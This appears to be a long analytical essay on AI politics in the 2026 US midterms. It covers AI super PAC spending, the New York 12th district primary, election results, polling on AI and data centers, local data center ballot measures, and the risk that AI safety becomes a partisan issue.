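Separate arms can also appeal to voters who dislike each other's politicians. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms ran similar ads in Texas, one for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the other for the Democrat Colin Allred. If one organisation had put its name on both kinds of ad, voters in both parties would have had reason to distrust it.

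None of those four ads mentions AI. That may be sensible, since a super PAC only needs its candidate to win, and the candidate will know who helped. But the spending influences politicians more than public opinion, and a win for one of these candidates is very weak evidence that voters liked the sponsor's position on AI.

Public First sent candidates a questionnaire to find out where they stood on subjects such as transparency, children's safety and national security, and some of its early ads were about policy, including one that supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI bill (Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026)). In July it announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026)).

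### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

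*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Guardrails Alliance added $250,000.

The primary was a poor test of AI policy because the two leading candidates both favoured AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without choosing lighter rules. The campaign also did not test whether catastrophic risk persuades people. One of Bores's ads featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A primary should still be a better test than a general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party and the national mood cannot decide the result.

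The result doesn't show much about the effect of spending either, because we don't know how the race would have gone if only one side had spent money, or if neither had. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and lost, but Bores might have won without the attacks, or finished much further behind without the support.

Leading the Future did achieve one of its aims, because state legislators now know that sponsoring an AI law could bring $8 million of attacks in a later campaign. Public First tried to limit this effect a week after the primary, when Carson promised in a statement that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The promise is believable after New York, but $15 million is a lot to spend on a losing candidate, and the network could not do it for many others.

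The industry did not follow up its success. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October even OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

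### The November results

The table lists the main results outside Leading the Future's safe seats, as Gage reports them.

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | |
| Public First's Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
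| Leading the Future's candidates | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
| Tomorrow Together's targets | | Senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall; Representatives Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan (all R) |
| Guardrails Alliance's targets | | Husted, Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely (all R); Jimmy Gomez (D, California) |

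Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina's Senate race, where the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while the Transformer tracker shows $3.2 million. According to Gage, the network lost all three of its competitive general-election bets, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. North Carolina may not belong in that count, because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as spending in the primary, which Buckhout won.

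The attacking groups' record of 11 for 11 is also slightly inflated. Both groups targeted Husted, so the list contains ten people.

Overall win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats should be given less weight for the same reason.

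### Party or position on AI?

By November 6, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, including more than 40 that they flipped. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) calls this the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

Party alone would have predicted almost every result in the table. Of the 21 different people it names, 14 of the 15 Republicans lost and five of the six Democrats won. The exceptions are Ricketts, the Republican who won, and Gomez, the Democrat who lost.

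Positions on AI add very little to that prediction. Among the Republicans, one of the five whom Public First supported won, compared with none of the ten whom Leading the Future supported or the other groups attacked. One extra win could easily be luck. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, Moskowitz, backed by the network that wants light rules, beat Singer, backed by the network that wants stronger ones.

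Other details support the same conclusion. Marques lost in an Alabama district that had been redrawn to favour Republicans, although Public First had spent $960,000 on the primary. In Ohio, Husted lost his Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him there. Tomorrow Together split $2.5 million between Ohio and Kansas, so unless its ads were extraordinarily effective, he lost for other reasons.

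Gomez's loss is the attacking groups' best evidence, because a swing to Democrats cannot explain why a Democrat lost. But it is only one race, in a Los Angeles district, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

Newsweek tried to link the defeats to AI using its scorecard, which runs from AI sceptic to AI booster. The day after the election, it counted 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats, and 13 of them (87%) were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose.

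That conclusion depends on the share of all House Republicans who are boosters, which Newsweek doesn't give. If that share is also about 87%, boosters lost about as often as other House Republicans. The table shows the probability of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 defeated Republicans if AI had no effect on who lost.

| Boosters among all House Republicans | Expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
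|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 85% | 12.8 | 60% |

The nearest available estimate is from NOTUS. Of the congressional Republicans it could assess, it classified nearly 70% as positive about AI. The comparison is rough because NOTUS used different categories and covered both chambers. If 70% is the right baseline, chance would produce Newsweek's result about one time in eight, so the result would be only mildly suggestive.

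The count was also early and covered well under half of the seats Republicans eventually lost. Its Senate figures are worse. Newsweek writes that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The article gets to three only by including Graham, who had received a lot of AI money but did not have a booster score.

A better study would compare Republicans in similar districts. Suppose Republicans in seats Trump carried by five to ten points lost nine points of support on average, but those who favoured AI rules lost only six. That would suggest their position helped them, provided they did not differ in other ways, such as being better known or more independent of Trump. With so few Republicans campaigning on AI safeguards in 2026, even this comparison would probably be inconclusive.

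### Did AI matter to voters?

Two polls appear to disagree about how much AI influenced voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. But in a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", said Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

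The pollsters measured different things. NBC's respondents rated how much AI and data centers mattered, and they could give other subjects the same rating. Cygnal's 1% is the share of people who chose AI over other options as what drove their vote. Of 100 voters, 56 could consider AI a major factor while 55 of those 56 care more about something else.

A voter who is angry about prices and blames a new data center for a higher electricity bill would probably name the cost of living when asked what drove their vote. The same voter could truthfully say that AI and data centers were a major factor if asked about them directly. The libertarian magazine Reason makes a version of this argument about an October NBC poll, in which only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, while a plurality named the cost of living.

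Both figures are poor measures of how many votes AI changed. The 56% probably includes many Democrats who disliked data centers but would have voted for a Democrat anyway. It could also include people who voted for a candidate because they wanted a data center built. The 1% is too strict a measure, because an issue can decide someone's vote without being their main concern. A voter who thinks two candidates are equally good on prices might choose between them on AI.

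The wording of the exit-poll question is also a problem for safety advocates. Gage says the question was about "AI and data centers", while Reason says it was about "AI data centers". In either version, the 56% could include people worried only about water supplies. The result therefore shows nothing specific about frontier AI, and advocates should not quote it as if more than half the country had voted on AI safety.

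Evidence from campaign ads is also mixed. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats ran ads against tech companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Yet Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's figures come from Dave Vorland of the industry-aligned Chamber of Progress.

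*Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving Democrats little to gain from the subject. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try these ads, in which case they would have done worse even if the ads helped. But campaign operatives from both parties, not just the industry's supporters, had doubts before the election, telling the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

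Voters still seemed to want AI regulated. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome AI rules but not punish anyone for failing to pass them.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters decided one AI-related issue directly, through 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The side opposing development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and other developments.

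These votes had local consequences, which makes them better evidence of opposition than a poll. The towns were not a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. But all 13 measures that favoured construction were defeated, which suggests that opponents did not win merely by choosing where to hold votes. These defeats also fit a Gallup survey from May, cited by Newsweek, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

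The opposition crossed party lines more clearly than anything in the congressional results. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that among the areas voting for restrictions "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans". He was describing areas rather than individual voters, but restrictions could hardly have passed in strongly Republican areas without many Republican votes.

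Whether these votes reflect views on catastrophic risk depends on why people cast them. Mills reports concerns about electricity bills, water and the environment, none of which has much to do with losing control of AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Persily thought that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the anxiety was about jobs, surveillance or catastrophe.

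The measures suggest that local effects mattered most. Voters in Perry, Ohio, imposed financial and operational conditions on large data center companies seeking tax breaks, which would fit an objection to the town's side of the deal. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, went further and wrote a ban into the city's charter, but companies can still build outside the city. Moving a data center to the next county would not address the fear that AI might kill everyone.

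Pollsters could separate these motives by asking opponents whether they would accept a data center that paid for its own electricity and used little water, and whether they would object to one in another state. People worried about bills should mostly accept the first and be indifferent to the second, while people worried about catastrophe should oppose both.

Enough local bans could still slow frontier AI, as Sanders's proposed moratorium could, whether or not voters intended that. But they would slow both careful and reckless developers and would not require anyone to examine a model before release. Persily pointed to incident reporting and testing before deployment as safeguards, but neither was on the ballot in Perry or Edgewater.

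## Whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

In 2026, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how he put AI risk in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. This was the clearest party cue on AI safety so far, and advocates had argued for years about how to avoid or withstand such an event. Seven weeks later, in November, voters in both Republican and Democratic areas restricted data centers.

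### Preventing a party split, or using one

Many advocates think a party split would be disastrous. If one party came to oppose AI safety on principle, it would weaken the rules whenever it won power, and dangerous systems might arrive during one of those periods. These advocates want joint warnings from experts on both sides, regular briefings for both parties, and a shared record of AI incidents so that politicians start from the same facts.

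Even if the parties split over AI safety, they might still agree on some measures. Gun control is among the most partisan subjects in American politics, yet voters in both parties widely support some limits, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Republicans could likewise oppose a new AI agency and still accept incident reporting. A split is therefore less of a problem for advocates who think audits and incident reporting would be enough than for those who think only a worldwide halt would be.

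Others would rather have one committed party than mild support from two. Both parties can agree with an idea and then ignore it, but a party that adopts a cause gives it activists, donors and a place on the agenda. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are the best evidence for this view, because Democrats could have passed all three alone. From January 2027, House Democrats can also block any bill that would preempt those laws.

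Some people regret that the AI safety movement kept its distance from the left. In the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, one reader argues that safety researchers with left-wing friends would have been warier of taking jobs at AI companies that then raced one another. Another replies that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so an alliance would join people who expect AI to transform the world with people who think it barely works.

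The bigger problem with relying on one party is that it has too few votes. Democrats won 54 Senate seats in November, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and 13 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A party can pass taxes and spending by simple majority, as Democrats did with their 2022 climate law, but a requirement to test AI models would be hard to fit into a budget bill. Laws that only one party supports are also easier to undo. Republicans cut many of the climate law's tax credits in their 2025 budget bill.

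### Passing laws quietly

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that AI policy becomes volatile once AI is a prominent issue, because voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the real reason, and politicians will attach AI to causes they already have. Bernie Sanders's support for a pause grew out of his long fight with corporations, and Josh Hawley's criticism of AI companies grew out of his fight with Big Tech. Support for AI rules may then rise and fall with the economy rather than with the danger from AI.

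Leicht would treat policies differently depending on whether they need public pressure or precision. Large payments to workers who lose their jobs will never pass without public pressure, Leicht argues, so advocates should have good proposals ready when politicians ask for them. Frontier AI rules and international treaties need precision, and badly written ones could be worse than nothing. Heavy-handed rules might, for example, lead companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht wants lawmakers to settle such questions without much public attention, and wants donors on both sides to spend money keeping these issues out of campaigns.

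Leicht accepts that public anger is effective at blocking policies. The federal moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because Nashville musicians, safety advocates and the audience of Steve Bannon's show all disliked it. But they did not agree on what should replace it.

Leicht raises and takes seriously the objection that this plan delays the public's say over a technology that could change everyone's life. He answers that representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the result. That is a fair answer for a law that voters can reverse, but it is less convincing if the law fails and AI does permanent damage, or if private negotiations favor whoever employs the most lobbyists.

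Companies may also have no reason to compromise while the public isn't paying attention. Leicht replies that they should settle now because angry voters will later demand terms that are worse for them. But that threat only works if someone is prepared to stir up those voters.

It may be too late for the quiet approach, now that President Trump posts about AI doom and candidates run ads about data centers. The details of legislation could still escape notice. In September, the same month as Trump's posts, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in private.

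### Avoiding other causes and populist language

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* proposes that safety organizations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep other causes to themselves, and that the movement deliberately recruit champions in both parties. It compares the movement to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with even odds of hitting Earth in 2035, but who posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would start to doubt that the asteroid was real and treat her as another political activist. The essay accepts that AI safety needs politics, such as limits on computing power and treaties with rivals, but objects to "hobby politics", meaning public opinions on immigration, housing or the Middle East.

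Some people in the movement reply that these causes are connected, because AI risk and other problems all come from a failure to cooperate. Even people who accept the rule against taking up unrelated causes will disagree about which causes are unrelated. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute signed a union-backed letter about workers' rights and AI. That may have won allies for safety rules, or it may have suggested to Republicans that the rules come with a labor agenda.

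Opponents can also attach a party label to AI safety. Trump tied AI risk to climate change in a week when the most prominent warnings came from the heads of AI companies. The essay predicts such attacks and argues only that advocates should not make them easier. That advice seems sensible and fits the experiment in which suspicion of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. But nobody appears to have tested whether an advocate's views on housing make people doubt a warning about AI.

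Populist language could also make AI safety look like one party's issue. Some advocates worry that attacks on self-serving elites win over part of the right but put off liberals, and they recommend wording that neither side associates with the other. Bernie Sanders is a counterexample, since he built a following on the left by attacking oligarchs.

Distrust of AI executives extends well beyond one party. In a national Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Populist language may therefore divide each party internally more than it divides Republicans from Democrats. It could still hurt advocates' efforts if it drives away moderates, or the company insiders whose warnings make the danger believable.

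### How climate change and public health divided the parties

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish two ways governments handle an issue. Usually a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups deals with it in technical language, and policy changes slowly. A dramatic event, a new moral argument or a social movement can push the issue into national party politics, where policy can change suddenly.

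Gun control followed this path. Officials treated it mainly as crime prevention until after 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. AI safety now has the steps on it too: an event (the Hugging Face break-in), a moral argument over whether the danger is real or a plot, and a movement.

Climate change is the comparison advocates fear most. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* points out that climate campaigners appealed to everyone, with talk of children's futures and pictures of polar bears, and the parties divided anyway. It gives three reasons:

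- Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened particular industries, which spent heavily to portray climate action as a left-wing cause.
- The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, were ones the left already liked.
- Climate activists took up other left-wing causes, which confirmed Republicans' suspicions.

The essay gives no evidence of how much each of these mattered, and the industry's money could have been enough even without the activists' mistakes. Party leaders mattered too. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, proposed a cap on carbon emissions. The right also doesn't oppose climate action in every country. One reader of the essay cites data showing that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support it.

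Covid-19 divided Americans within months. Leaders sent different signals while voters were still forming opinions, and the rules affected everyone's daily life, so whether someone wore a mask could show which side they were on.

AI safety resembles climate change in several ways. Many of the remedies for both involve regulation and treaties, a wealthy industry has funded opposition to strict rules, and the president uses the word "hoax" for both. Opponents of action on either can also point to an obvious drawback, which for AI is the risk of falling behind China. Goddard identifies this as a particular concern of Trump's voters.

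The AI industry is divided about regulation. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump was responding to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had called for more government oversight. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia sided with him. Industry support helped with the ozone layer, where companies cooperated on a solution and the parties never split as they did over climate. AI companies are less dependable allies, since OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future while the company's chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

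AI safety rules would also burden ordinary people much less than climate or Covid policies did. A testing requirement for a handful of companies does not change how anyone drives, heats a home or goes to church, so voters have fewer personal reasons to resent it. They would have more reason to resent a halt that raised the price of AI services or hurt retirement savings. Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI may not polarize voters as earlier economic shocks did, because its effects are so uncertain. However, their experiment used speeches with no party label, and party labels were central to the climate and Covid splits.

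### Party attitudes to AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, has the best trend data on AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats. By May 2026, the gap was 12 points. Axios reports that gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that large technology companies had leaned left for a decade, but that every AI company in the group except Anthropic had since shifted right.

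As a rough comparison, the ten highest-rated companies in The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) had an average party gap of 2.3 points, so OpenAI's was about five times as large. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because companies that nearly everybody likes tend to have small gaps.

Anthropic had a party gap of only one point and ranked 15th overall, far above OpenAI at 68th. According to The Washington Times (2026), the poll had not included Anthropic before, so it is unknown whether its gap has changed. The newspaper also writes that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. The party gaps do not support this, because they measure the difference between the two parties' views, not how favorable either party is.

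The trend began before Trump returned to office and ended after technology executives had spent more than a year seeking his administration's favor. The timing suggests voters were responding to the companies' politics, though Democrats' worries about jobs and data centers could also explain it. Either way, voters' opinions of a company are a poor guide to their views on regulation, since a Republican can admire OpenAI and still want the government to test its models.

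Other polls find smaller differences, or some convergence. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned pollster, found that Republicans viewed AI favorably by a net 17 points and Democrats by a net 2, and noted that most other issues divided the parties more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most, which narrowed the gap.

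The Gallup and Harris results are compatible. Harris compared 2026 with 2024, while the decline Gallup found took place within the last year. Harris also asked about named companies, which people may judge by their products or their leaders' politics, while Gallup asked about businesses in general.

### Anthropic and the party label

It is surprising that Republicans and Democrats differ so little in their views of Anthropic, because the company has given Republicans several reasons to associate AI safety with their opponents. Early in 2026, it refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Republicans may turn against both Anthropic and AI safety if they come to see safety as the company's cause and the company as Trump's enemy.

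The May poll found little sign of this, though many respondents had probably not followed the dispute about defense contracts. Trump drew more attention to it in September, when he claimed that the administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. His claim implies that an AI company can be dangerous enough for the government to restrain, which is hard to reconcile with his calling AI risk a hoax.

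Musk led the campaign against "woke" AI guardrails in 2024, according to Axios, but by September 2026 he was among the executives asking for more oversight of AI. Conservatives who dislike political correctness in chatbots can evidently still worry about dangerous models, but advocates may have to explain which kind of safety they mean.

Anthropic gave its political money to the nonprofit arm of Public First, whose network backs candidates in both parties, so its giving is less one-sided than its critics suggest. But most of the candidates who won with the network's support in its main November races were Democrats, which makes its new allies in Congress a more Democratic group than the full set of candidates it backed. Those results may make Republicans find David Sacks more plausible when he describes AI alarm as the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials,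 as he already does.

Many safety advocates do not want Anthropic to represent them. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

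The signers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who both want to stop the race to superintelligence. Another signer, Guillaume Verdon, is one of the best-known accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible with few rules. He is known in that role as Beff Jezos. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed, and so did Tim Estes, chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, the pro-AI group that supported Republicans in the midterms.

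A Republican who distrusts Anthropic can now find safety advocates who agree, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole movement as the company's marketing. But the signers agree more on opposing Anthropic than on policy. Soares can object that Anthropic builds dangerous systems, and an accelerationist that it wants rules for everyone else. The statement proposes no law, and these signers would probably disagree about any law strict enough to satisfy Soares.

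### Three tests of polarization

An issue is clearly polarized when the gap between the parties' voters is widening, party leaders send opposing signals, and activists have sorted themselves by party. These three tests give different results for safety rules, AI companies and data centers.

| Test | Safety rules | AI companies | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap between voters | Not established | Yes for OpenAI and several others; unknown for Anthropic | Probably on environmental harm; not established on limits to building |
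| Opposed signals from leaders | Partly, and more so since September 2026 | Partly | Partly, but many Republicans have turned critical |
| Activists sorted by party | No | No | No |

The most worrying sign of a party split among voters on safety rules comes from polls on whether AI is developing too fast. The party gap was much wider in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's June poll, but the two are not directly comparable. Pew has asked the same question since 2021 and found the parties' levels of concern converging by 2025.

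Polls taken just after Trump's posts show no clear change in the gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious on September 18–21. The gap was similar in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI.

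*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the posts. It found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of that size. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Over a quarter (28%) believed that he put safety first. Many had evidently not noticed his position, so the poll cannot show how they will react if he keeps repeating it.

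Two weeks later, 86% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least slightly more than half of them would have supported the standards, even if the other 14% of respondents were all Republicans.

Voters divide more over data centers. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll that 商傳媒 reported, Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to want limits on construction, but a single poll cannot show whether the gap is growing. Democrats accounted for much of the past year's rise in concern about AI's environmental effects, so the parties have probably moved apart on that question. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) nonetheless presented a September poll on those effects as a sign of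 agreement.

Leaders are further apart than voters. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report a study of 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Between January and mid-October 2026, the candidates' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in their press releases. Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the study. The counts don't show what the candidates said about technology. The most common subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools, so Democrats have talked much more about those than about tests for frontier models.

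Republican leaders disagree about AI regulation. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has pressed for state regulation against Trump's wishes, and Hawley wants mandatory testing. Trump has also been inconsistent, signing a safety accord with AI companies two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. He is friendly with Nvidia and hostile to Anthropic, while populists in both parties attack the whole industry. Only New York has enacted a moratorium on data centers, but Mills and Curi note that legislators have proposed bans in both Republican and Democratic states.

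Voters could push leaders further apart by rewarding one party for its position on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. On September 22, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage on the issue, a week after a New York Times/Siena poll had put Republicans ahead by two points. Rothschild reports a wide age gap in the Times/Siena poll, with Republicans leading by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those under 30. If young voters turn AI into a Democratic issue, Republican politicians will have less to gain from supporting safety rules.

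Activists remain the least divided by party. Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence, Public First has an arm for each party, and a group with Tea Party roots has protested against data centers that progressives also oppose. But the money for attacking the industry came largely from the Democratic side in 2026. If Democratic donors keep paying for most of the attacks, conservative activists may find it harder to join a campaign against AI companies without seeming to help Democrats.
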